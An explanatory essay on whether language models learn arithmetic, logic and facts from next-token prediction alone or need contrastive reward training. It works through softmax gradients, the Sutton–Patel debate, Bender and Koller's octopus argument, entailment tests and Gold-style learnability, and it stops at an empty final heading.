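# Whether language models learn logic and facts from the statistics of text, or need training that contrasts true and false outputs

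## How do text prediction and reward for correct answers train a model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it on very large collections of existing text. These contain many true statements and valid arguments, along with mistakes, jokes, lies and fiction, and nothing reliably marks which is which. Developers then usually train the model further on signals that mark some outputs as better than others. Some researchers hold that predicting text is enough for a network to learn the rules of arithmetic and logic and a good deal about the world. Others hold that prediction teaches only the statistics of what people write, and that learning rules requires training that treats correct and incorrect outputs differently. Researchers also disagree about whether this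 second kind of training produces rules or better-chosen patterns.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists sentences whose last words a model might have to predict. The model could learn some mathematics from "The square root of 4 is 2" and a fact about literature from "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". It could also learn to associate professors with men from many sentences like "The professor said that he". The training procedure is the same in all of these cases and does not distinguish facts from stereotypes.

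### The stages of training

Next-token prediction trains a network on existing text, one token at a time. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin define the log loss as minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.51 if that probability was 0.6, and about 2.30 if it was 0.1. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. Training then moves to the next position, using the real text as context regardless of what the network predicted. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

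A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this with more next-token prediction, using chosen examples of instructions followed by good answers. The loss stays the same, and every example is positive, so the model is never shown a bad answer marked as bad.

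Training on human preferences marks some answers as better than others. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, on those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The chosen answer can still be wrong. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, adapted from a dataset of such comparisons, asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the chosen answer states that in the US all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies.

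Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding correct answers. The model answers a question that a program can check, such as a sum. In the version that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the program returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and training raises the average reward. The answers are on-policy samples, meaning that the model in its current state produced them, so the model is trained on its own mistakes. A training signal is contrastive if it labels outputs as correct or incorrect and treats the two differently. Developers can supply the incorrect outputs in several ways.

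### One sum under both signals

Suppose that a model continues "7 + 5 =" with 12, 13 or 11, at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Write z for the scores and p for the probabilities. Softmax sets

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

so the log probability of answer i, the one in the text, is zᵢ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Now raise one score zⱼ slightly. The first term changes only if j is the answer in the text, and the second changes at the rate pⱼ. Hence

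rate of change of log pᵢ with zⱼ = (1 if j = i, otherwise 0) − pⱼ

This is observed minus predicted. The gradient of the loss is predicted minus observed, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction. One occurrence of "7 + 5 = 12" therefore changes the three scores in proportion to +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The changes add up to zero, which *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes as a redistribution of probability among the answers. Prediction therefore lowers the scores of both wrong answers without anybody having labelled them wrong, and it lowers the likelier one more.

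But each update lowers the scores of whichever answers the text doesn't contain at that point. When "7 + 5 = 13" turns up, the scores change by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. If answer j has frequency qⱼ in the corpus and the model gives it probability pⱼ, its score changes by qⱼ − pⱼ on average. In a corpus with the three answers in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, individual updates still change the scores, but the average change is zero for every score. The same holds for the weights of a whole network, because the gradients of the log probabilities, each weighted by its own probability, sum to zero. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) includes this general identity.

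For the reward, the quantity to raise is the mean reward r̄ = Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ. Each probability pᵢ changes with zⱼ at the rate pᵢ × ((1 if i = j, otherwise 0) − pⱼ). Multiplying by rᵢ and summing over the answers gives pⱼrⱼ − pⱼ Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ, or

rate of change of mean reward with zⱼ = pⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)

*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) gives the same derivation for the general case. If the answer 12 earns a reward of 1 and the other answers earn 0, the mean reward is 0.6, and the average update is +0.24 for 12 and −0.18 and −0.06 for the other two.

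| Answer | Probability | One text with "12" | Average over a corpus in the same proportions | Average with reward for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 13 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 11 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.06 |

The reward update shrinks as the model improves (it is +0.09 when the probability of 12 is 0.9), but it does not reach zero while any wrong answer has some probability.

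The last column is 0.6 times the third. *GFT* (2026) explains this factor by treating training on a demonstrated answer as equivalent to giving that answer a reward of 1 divided by its current probability. When a question has one right answer and the text always contains it, the two signals change the scores in the same direction and differ only in strength. This difference matters when the model rarely produces the right answer. If 12 had a probability of 0.001, a single text with "12" would raise its score by 0.999, while the average reward update would be about a thousandth of that, because the model would almost never produce a 12 for the checker to accept.

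In practice, developers often subtract the mean reward from each sample's reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that this leaves the average update unchanged and makes single steps less noisy. But it changes the effect of a wrong sample. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a sampled 13 produces no update. After the subtraction, its reward becomes −0.6, which lowers the score of 13 by 0.42 and raises the score of 12 by 0.36 and that of 11 by 0.06.

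### Matching frequencies and satisfying a checker

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, compare training methods by the distribution of answers each one moves the model towards. Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning move it towards the distribution in the data. Reward for correct answers moves it towards its own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. For 7 + 5, the first target includes any wrong answers in the corpus, while the second gives 12 a probability of 1.

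If nearly every text has 12, the two targets coincide and the choice of signal hardly matters. The targets differ when texts disagree. Suppose a common slip makes 13 the majority answer in the corpus, and a model has matched the corpus with probabilities of 0.3 for 12, 0.6 for 13 and 0.1 for 11. Prediction keeps the model at these probabilities, while the reward gives an average update of +0.21 for 12, −0.18 for 13 and −0.03 for 11. The targets also differ when the corpus lacks the answer. Perhaps nobody has written out the sum of two particular nine-digit numbers, but a program can still check the model's attempt. However, the reward formula doesn't refer to arithmetic, so a checker whose answer key wrongly listed 13 would push the model towards 13 just as steadily.

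Two things limit the harm from a mixed corpus. First, prediction matches the frequencies in each context, so a model can match its corpus perfectly and still give 12 almost every time under the heading of an answer key, and 13 more often in a list of common mistakes. Second, a user can get the likeliest answer without further training by lowering the temperature, a setting that divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the model that gives 12 a probability of 0.6 produces it about 999 times in 1,000. But when most of the corpus gives the wrong answer, 13, a low temperature makes that answer nearly certain.

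Whether matching frequencies is a defect depends on the purpose. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) treats the goal of question answering as giving a good answer, not matching the distribution of answers. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the related point that if a model's best answer has a probability p above one half of being right, the model gets the most questions right by always giving that answer, rather than giving it a fraction p of the time.

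The spread of answers can indicate how likely each one is to be right, though. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. In a calibrated model, an answer that takes up 70% of the samples is right about 70% of the time. Across four datasets, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably close to calibrated, but models with later instruction training were not. Some of the narrowing follows from the update itself. If the checker accepts both "12" and "twelve", at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the formula gives them +0.16 and +0.08, so "12" becomes even more likely relative to "twelve", although both are right. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised update would preserve the ratio between the two probabilities, and say it changes in practice partly because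 random errors accumulate over many steps.

The example also makes a larger simplification by treating the three scores as independent. One set of weights computes them along with the scores for 7 + 6, 8 + 5 and every other text, so an update on one sum changes the others. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in networks that play exploration games, in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Training that made the action "descend" less likely in corridors without stairs also made it less likely at staircases the network had not yet reached, where the action was needed. These networks were not language models, but language models also share weights across contexts. The formulas for one sum don't show whether an update on 7 + 5 affects other sums by teaching the model to add or by teaching it to write 12 after a 7 and a 5.

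### Three claims in one dispute

People who say that a model "needs" a contrastive signal may mean that it can't learn a rule without one. A rule here is a procedure that gives the right answer even when the frequencies in the training data favor a different one. They may instead mean that the model can't represent truth without the signal, so its internal activations won't differ systematically between true and false statements. Or they may mean that, without the signal, the model's outputs won't match what it represents as true.

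A model can have one of these without another. A base model that continues a careless pupil's homework might compute 12 internally but still write 13, because 13 is the better prediction of that page. It would be wrong only in what it writes. Similarly, if a model follows the question about the capital of France with more questions, that is no evidence that it lacks the fact. Conversely, a network might add correctly but have no internal feature shared by true statements about sums, rivers and dates. That would refute the claim about rules and leave the claim about truth open.

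A higher score after reward training could mean either that the model has learned new rules or that it more often says what it could already work out. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics problems and concluded that penalties for wrong answers refine knowledge the model already has. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes such training as shifting probability within the distribution that pretraining produced, because a penalty term keeps the model near its starting point. If this is right, the higher score mostly reflects a change in what the model says. One way to check is to measure how often a base model succeeds at least once in many attempts (pass@k).

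### Telling a rule from a surface regularity

A surface regularity, or shortcut, is a pattern that predicts right answers in the training data but fails when the data change. A model that relies on a shortcut can still answer familiar questions correctly, so an ordinary test score cannot rule out that it is using one.

The most direct test is to change the inputs. Jurafsky and Martin require that a system not be trained on the items in its test set, but this is a minimum, because a new word problem about apples may resemble thousands of old ones. Harder tests use numbers longer than any in the training data, or add irrelevant details to a problem. Researchers who control the training corpus can also make the most frequent answer differ from the one the rule gives, and see which the model outputs. Failing these tests is less informative than passing them, because a network may have a procedure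 that works only up to a certain length, just as a person who can do long addition can still make mistakes with forty-digit numbers.

Researchers can also look for the mechanism inside the model. In interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, they have found that language models represent the grammatical structure of sentences and which expressions refer to the same person. For addition, they could look for a component that computes the carry. The model may not use information that an observer can read from its activations, so a stronger test is to change the component's output and check the answer. If the component handles the carry, forcing a carry in 41 + 32 should change the answer from 73 to 83.

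Another test is to check how much probability the model gives to wrong answers. A model that puts 0.6 on 12 passes any test that looks only at its most likely answer, even though 40% of its probability is on errors. A model that applied the rule would give 13 and 11 almost no probability. If the wrong answers instead rank by how often they occur in the corpus, that suggests the model is using a surface regularity. However, where three in ten of the relevant texts contain 13, even a base model that has the rule should put 0.3 on 13, because matching that frequency lowers its prediction loss. The probabilities of wrong answers are therefore most informative in contexts where the text is reliable, and on sums that the corpus does not contain.

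## Can text alone show what is true and what follows from what?

Some researchers argue that text lacks something any learner needs to find out what is true, so a larger corpus or a better network wouldn't help. This is a stronger objection to text prediction than that it copies people's mistakes. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks the missing thing is a goal, while the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think it is a connection between words and the things people use them to talk about.

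### Sutton's argument from goals

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that language models have no ground truth. He made the argument in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025. A system with a goal can act well or badly, because some actions bring the goal closer and others don't. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward. Sutton says a language model has no goal, so no reply is better than another and there is "no right thing to say". Without a right answer, he concludes, there is no ground truth. A prior has to be a first guess at some truth, so he rejects the common view that text prediction gives a model a useful prior, which it can then improve through experience.

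Patel objected that a model in training predicts the next token and is then adjusted if the prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, whereas a model of the world would predict what happens after the language model says it. He added that a language model does not adjust when a user's reply is unexpected.

The step from "no goal" to "no ground truth" is weak. Sutton himself mentions that a system can have ground truth without reward, by predicting what will happen in the world and then seeing what happens. A forecaster who can't influence the weather can still be wrong about it. So a system without a goal may still have ground truth, and the argument depends on what the system predicts. Sutton objects that a language model predicts what people say, not what happens. This is fair for a model trained on opinion columns, but it fits less well with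 chess records, laboratory notebooks or the printed output of programs, where the text gives an action and then its result. A model that predicts the result is predicting something that happened, although it happened to somebody else and the author may have recorded it wrongly.

In October 2025, Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* went further and described imitation as reinforcement learning in episodes one token long. The model guesses a token and receives a reward in proportion to how well it predicted the real one. The comparison is reasonable, but this reward depends on what the text says, whether or not it is true. Take again the model that has matched a corpus in which 13 is the majority answer to 7 + 5, with 0.3 for 12, 0.6 for 13 and 0.1 for 11. Suppose it samples one answer and receives 1 if the answer matches the text and 0 otherwise. Each answer's average reward rⱼ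 is then its frequency in the corpus, which equals the model's probability pⱼ, and the mean reward r̄ is 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.46. The update pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄) is −0.048 for 12, +0.084 for 13 and −0.036 for 11, so the reward moves the model further towards the common mistake. If the reward is instead the log probability of the real token, the model stays at the corpus frequencies. Both rewards score the model against the text, which gives a wrong answer to this sum 70% of the time.

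Patel agrees that learning what a human was likely to say is not learning from ground truth, but he argues that it helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. His evidence is that developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications, and that they couldn't have done so from scratch, because a network with random weights would never produce an olympiad proof by chance and earn the reward. He also compares two Go programs, AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaZero, which used none. Both became superhuman, and AlphaZero was better. Patel concludes that human data may be unnecessary in the end without being harmful at the start. Go is well suited to training without human data, though, because even a beginner playing against itself wins some games and so earns some reward.

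Sutton and Patel mean different things by "ground truth". Sutton means what the world does after a system acts or predicts, which the system can compare with its goal or prediction. Patel means a check that doesn't depend on how people usually write, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. He counts the tests that developers build for models as ground truth, though he notes, when stating Sutton's case, that people made those tests too.

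Sutton and Patel come closest to agreeing on mathematics. When Patel brought up the olympiad, Sutton replied that "the math problems are different". He sees working out the consequences of assumptions as computation, similar to planning, and people can give a system the goal of finding a proof. The empirical world, by contrast, "has to be learned". So for logic and arithmetic, Sutton's objection applies to text prediction but not to later training with a checker. For facts about the physical world, he rejects the whole approach, including reinforcement learning on top of a language model. In his view, researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it, and more scalable methods then overtake them. This forecast about research programmes could come true even if text taught models a great deal.

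### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it. They argue that a learner can't recover this relation from text alone, because text contains only one side of it, the form.

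Their main illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages the small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat B's past replies to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of a couple of sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

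When Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a base model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice in such cases, which counts against Bender and Koller's expectation that a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This evidence is not conclusive, because chatbots have had training beyond text prediction and a web corpus contains far more about bears than the messages sent over a cable between two islands.

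They also point out that infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television. Sutton makes a similar argument about animals, which he says learn by trial and error and never from examples of correct behaviour. These observations about how people and animals learn don't establish what a very different learner could learn from trillions of words.

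Bender and Koller acknowledge that their argument covers only systems trained just to predict text, which is a narrower scope than its conclusion suggests. If a dataset pairs two sentences with the label "entailed", they count the label as information beyond form, and they allow that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from it. Combined with labels for pairs in which one sentence doesn't follow from the other, such labels are a contrastive signal. Bender and Koller also warn against confusing what a speaker intends to convey with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. The octopus thought experiment therefore bears on reference, and only indirectly on truth.

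The octopus argument bears even less on logic. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it could notice that nobody on the cable reports having two coconuts and then, in the next sentence, having none. It might learn a good deal about "two", "none" and "not" this way. Bender and Koller accept that text carries some reflection of meaning, so whether prediction teaches logic and arithmetic depends on how much that reflection contains.

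### What assertions in code reveal

Programming code allows a precise version of the question. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code published on GitHub, without any example of what a program does when it runs. They consider it absurd to expect such a model to execute a program correctly. But programmers also write unit tests, which check other code with lines like "assert x == 3". People tend to write assertions that pass, so the tests contain information about what expressions evaluate to. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use this information only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests.

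In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much assertions could at best reveal about meaning. Their idealised learner can query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must represent every expression in a way that shows which expressions are equal in any given context.

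A learner can use an oracle to work out which expressions are equal if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. The position of the first match is the representation. If "8" is the first string with the value eight, then 2 + 6 and 5 + 3 both get the position of "8", and every expression with another value gets a different position. The learner gets every equality right without ever finding out what eight is.

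The result fails in general once values depend on context, as they do when a program assigns a value to a variable. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages, each with a constant M that is either a whole number or infinity. Programs in these languages test whether a number n is less than M. Suppose M is infinite, so every test comes out true, and the learner stops after finitely many questions, none about a number above a million. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,000,001, so it builds the same representation in both cases. That representation must be wrong in one of them for n = 1,000,001.

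Merrill and colleagues read this as a limit on learning meaning from text. They expect natural language to be harder still, though they make no strong claim about it. But the example doesn't depend on anything specific to text, since a human programmer with the same test results couldn't tell a very large M from an infinite one either. The oracle also provides more information than a corpus in one respect, because the learner can propose a false equation and find out that it is false. Published code contains mostly assertions that pass, and separate theorems cover what a learner can do with only true examples.

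### Reading entailment from sentence probabilities

Ordinary prose has no assert statements, as code does, but writers have reasons for putting one sentence after another. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, used this to argue that text probabilities contain information about logical relations. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is. An ideal language model gives each text the exact probability that people produce it.

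The simplest case assumes speakers who pick sentences at random from those they believe to be true. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. Suppose that a third of speakers have no cat, a third have one and a third have two, and that each speaker has ten true sentences to choose from. For owners of two cats, these include both "I have two cats" and "I have a cat." Each speaker says any particular pair of their true sentences with probability 1/100, so "I have two cats. I have a cat." has a probability of 1/3 × 1/100, or 1/300. "I have two cats" said twice has the same probability. In the other direction, "I have a cat. I have two cats." also has a probability of 1/300, but "I have a cat" said twice has a probability of 2/300, because owners of one cat can say it too. By this test, having two cats entails having a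 cat, but not the reverse.

Nobody talks like this, so the main theorem assumes speakers who follow principles that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for conversation. They try to be informative and brief. In the model, a text becomes more probable the more it tells the listener and less probable the more effort it takes, and repeating known information tells the listener nothing. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x$) for the probability that a text consists of x alone. The test is that x entails y if and only if

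p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat", with invented numbers:

1. One text in 1,000 consists of y alone, and one in 1,000,000 begins with y said twice. The right-hand ratio is 0.001. Since the second y adds no information, this ratio reflects only the effort of saying y instead of stopping.
2. One text in 2,000 consists of x alone, and one in 2,000,000 begins with x followed by y. The left-hand ratio is also 0.001.
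3. The ratios are equal. "I have a cat" is therefore as redundant after "I have two cats" as it is after itself, and the test reports an entailment.

If y were "One is orange", it would add something new after x, and the left-hand ratio would be higher than the right-hand one.

The proof depends on what speakers believe, and their beliefs need not be true. A corpus written by people with many false beliefs could still show what follows from what, as long as they avoid saying what they think is false. But the proof assumes that for every possible state of belief, some speakers hold it. If everyone who believed a bird was a swan also believed it was white, the text probabilities would be the same as if "it is a swan" entailed "it is white", although logic allows black swans. An ideal model's probabilities are therefore not enough to distinguish a logical consequence from a belief that all the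 writers share. Knowing that one sentence entails another is also not enough to know whether the first is true. To infer facts from text probabilities, one must also assume that people are usually right about the matter in question.

Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences in a corpus is also difficult in practice, because a sentence becomes exponentially rarer as it gets longer. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences of text for four-word sentences, roughly the amount used to train the 2020 model GPT-3. For ten-word sentences it would need about 10¹⁷, which means each extra word multiplies the requirement by about fifteen.

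A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence that is absent from its training text, so it doesn't have to rely on counts. But the test uses the probability that somebody says y twice in a row. Such repetition is rare in real text, so a model can estimate its probability badly with little effect on prediction loss. One simulation had three possible worlds, seven utterances and speakers who followed the assumed principles exactly. In it, a model that predicted each utterance from the previous two separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did.

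### The reversed test

Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailed or not. Each pair's score was the logarithm of the left-hand ratio minus the logarithm of the right-hand one. The score should be about zero for entailed pairs and higher for pairs in which the second sentence adds information.

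The score distinguished entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly. But entailed pairs had higher scores, the opposite of what was predicted. The reversed test worked better for models that were better at predicting text. It also improved over the course of one model's training, rising sharply after about a billion tokens. However, the predicted direction worked better for pairs that depended on "and" or "or", and it mostly held for pairs that depended on numbers.

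This is probably because people are much more redundant than the theory assumes. Merrill and colleagues checked how often the sixth sentence in a run of six already followed from the first five, using books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and online answers. It did in 0.24% to 1.88% of cases, depending on the source. They roughly estimate that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000 times. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, such as a reviewer's insistence that the fruit in the beer was "Not an orange- a lemon". Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer lists the faults of a restaurant's oysters and then says they were fairly disappointing. A Wikipedia article on a fossil animal rules out the alternatives and then states which group the animal probably belonged to.

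Repetition by itself doesn't seem to explain the reversal. People may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, so Merrill and colleagues derived a version of the test that corrects for this by repeating the first sentence several times. The result was still reversed. They think the more likely cause is that writers explain things. A chain of reasons makes its conclusion easier to understand, so writers often state the conclusion even though it follows from what they have just said. If they do this often enough, an entailed sentence becomes more likely than a new one. This account is preliminary, since it doesn't predict which constructions will be exceptions. Errors in the models' probability estimates could also have caused the reversal.

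The evidence supports a weaker claim than the 2022 theorem. Text probabilities carry information about entailment, and models pick some of it up without any labels, which is hard to reconcile with the view that form contains no usable signal about meaning. But the formula proved for ideal speakers gives the wrong answer on most human text. According to an erratum to the theorem, the test can also mistake rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other for entailments. To find out which direction of the test worked, the researchers had to compare its scores with human labels that marked some examples as entailed and others as not.

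The score may also partly reflect word overlap. A sentence that reuses words from the previous one is easier to predict, and entailed sentences in these collections may reuse more words. Bender and Koller cite earlier work by McCoy and colleagues on one of the same collections, in which BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on overlap between the two sentences. BERT fell well below chance on pairs designed to defeat that strategy. Merrill and colleagues compared their test with a baseline that used only sentence length, which wouldn't detect overlap. The score's improvement with better models fits either explanation, since better predictors make better use of both meaning and repeated words.

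### What would make a model's words refer to things

Even with a perfect entailment test, the octopus would not know what coconuts are. A model could represent all the relations between sentences correctly while none of its internal states was about anything outside language. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gap can be closed without giving a model eyes or a body in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first posted in 2023, final version February 2026).

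*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gave it the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but was not selected to do so. Cells in the visual system that respond to edges meet both conditions, because evolution favoured animals whose cells did this. The second condition also makes error possible. Smoke without a fire is not an error, because smoke has no function to fail at, but a cell that responds when no edge is present has failed at its function.

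Language models can meet the condition on information, since people write about the world and what they write varies with it. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks or ancient cities, which they know from books and teachers. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model depends entirely on such testimony, while a person doesn't. A critic can object that someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn from a description what a zebra is, but a model trained on text has learned no words by seeing what they refer to.

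For the condition on selection, they rely mainly on training after text prediction. When developers train a model to give more accurate answers, whether an answer succeeds depends on how the world is. Internal states that help the model answer accurately persist because of the information they carry. On this account, feedback on accuracy supplies the standard Sutton said was missing, by which an answer can be wrong. The feedback doesn't have to make the model reliable, because a state can have the function of tracking something and still get it wrong.

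How well this works depends on who judges accuracy. If people choose between two answers and prefer the one that sounds right, training favours states that track what those people believe. For example, the rater who accepted that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies favoured a false answer about ketchup. A program that checks sums doesn't have this weakness, but programs can check few facts about the world. A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary objects more fundamentally that selection and causal links establish only correlation, and that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim understanding, and they say explicitly that a state can represent something in a system that has no mind.

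They are more cautious about text prediction alone, which they say "may sometimes be enough". Their best case is a model that predicts legal moves in a board game. The legal moves depend on the position of the pieces, so an internal record of the position improves prediction, and training can select for it. Experiments have found such records in these models and shown that they affect the predicted moves. The same reasoning would apply to a corpus of reliable sums, where the next token depends only on the numbers. It applies less well to general text. When writers disagree about an event, the next token depends on the event but also on who is writing, who they are writing for and what mistaken beliefs they hold, so training selects for internal states that track all of these.

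## Can a learner find the boundary between true and false from true examples only?

The learner that Merrill and colleagues studied could propose that two expressions were equal and find out that they weren't. A learner that only reads text can't test its guesses this way. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have asked what such a learner can work out if everything it reads is true. Real corpora contain errors, but assuming that they don't isolates the question of whether a learner also needs examples of falsehoods marked as false.

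### Gold's game

E. Mark Gold defined the standard version of the problem in 1967. A learner knows a class of candidate sets, and an opponent picks one of them as the target. The opponent reads out the target's members one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, but must get to every member eventually. After each example the learner guesses which candidate is the target, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the target in the limit if all its guesses from some point on are correct. A class is identifiable if one learner can do this for every set in the class, whatever order the opponent chooses. The game applies to truth when each candidate is the set of statements that would be true if the world were a certain way.

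Suppose that a library either lets people borrow up to some number of books or sets no limit. The true statements are "You may borrow 1 book", "You may borrow 2 books" and so on, up to the limit if there is one. If each statement is represented by its number, the candidates are all the sets {1, …, n}, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. No learner can identify every set in this class from positive examples:

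1. Suppose that some learner could. The opponent begins with 1, 1, 1 and so on. Continued for ever, this would be a complete list of {1}, so the learner must at some point guess {1}.
2. The opponent then switches to 2 and repeats it. Continued for ever, the sequence would now be a complete list of {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point guess {1, 2}.
3. The opponent moves on to 3, then 4, and each time waits for the learner to guess the matching finite set.
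4. The resulting sequence contains every positive whole number, so it is a proper list of the infinite set. But the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely many times, so it never settles on the infinite one.

A learner that always guesses the smallest limit that fits its examples will never conclude that there is no limit. If a learner instead guesses "no limit" when the limit is actually 30, it will never find out, because everything it reads would also be true without a limit.

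Suppose the opponent must instead read out every number and say whether it belongs to the set. The learner can guess "no limit" until it hears a number that doesn't belong, and from then on guess the largest member it has heard so far. If the limit is 30, the opponent will eventually read out a number above 30 and say it doesn't belong, which rules out the infinite set. Once the learner has also heard 30, its guess is correct and stays correct.

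Gold proved that labels have this effect for every countable class (one whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate listed before the true set differs from it on some item, and the label on that item eventually eliminates the candidate. Positive examples can eliminate a candidate only if it lacks something true, so they never eliminate one that contains all the truths and some falsehoods.

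Even a learner that finds the boundary may never be able to confirm it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a class with just two sets, all strings and the strings of even length. The learner should guess "even length" until it reads a string of odd length. But no fixed number of examples guarantees that the guess is right, because the first string of odd length may still be to come. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) says that valid examples eventually falsify wrong hypotheses but never confirm correct ones. This is too optimistic for identification, because no valid example falsifies a guess that contains the whole correct set and other strings too.

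### When positive examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of sets a learner can identify from positive examples. Every set L in the class must have a tell-tale, which is a finite subset T of L such that no other set in the class contains T and lies entirely inside L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the true set is a smaller one inside L.

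In the library example, the number 30 alone is a tell-tale for the set {1, …, 30}, because every candidate that contains 30 also contains everything below it. The infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of numbers has a largest member m, and {1, …, m} contains the whole collection. Without the infinite set, the class would be identifiable.

A learner can sometimes identify infinite sets from true examples only, even when some of the sets lie inside others. For example, the sets might be the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on for every whole number. The number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, and the learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples it has read.

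Every finite class of sets is identifiable too. The learner sorts the candidates so that each set comes before any larger set that contains it, and guesses the first one that fits the examples so far. If the library's limit could only be a number up to 100 or no limit, the learner would guess the largest number it had read, and switch to "no limit" once it read a number above 100. A neural network with a fixed number of weights, stored at finite precision, can represent only finitely many sets, so Gold's proof doesn't rule out that it could find the right one among them.

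But *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact identification can take a lot of memory. It studies finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol and then accept or reject it. With 10 states and two symbols, the paper's formula allows for up to about 10²³ machines. The paper proves that to identify the exact set of accepted strings, a learner needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of states. With far less memory, it can still learn a set that contains no invalid strings and leaves out only some short valid ones.

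### Detecting false outputs

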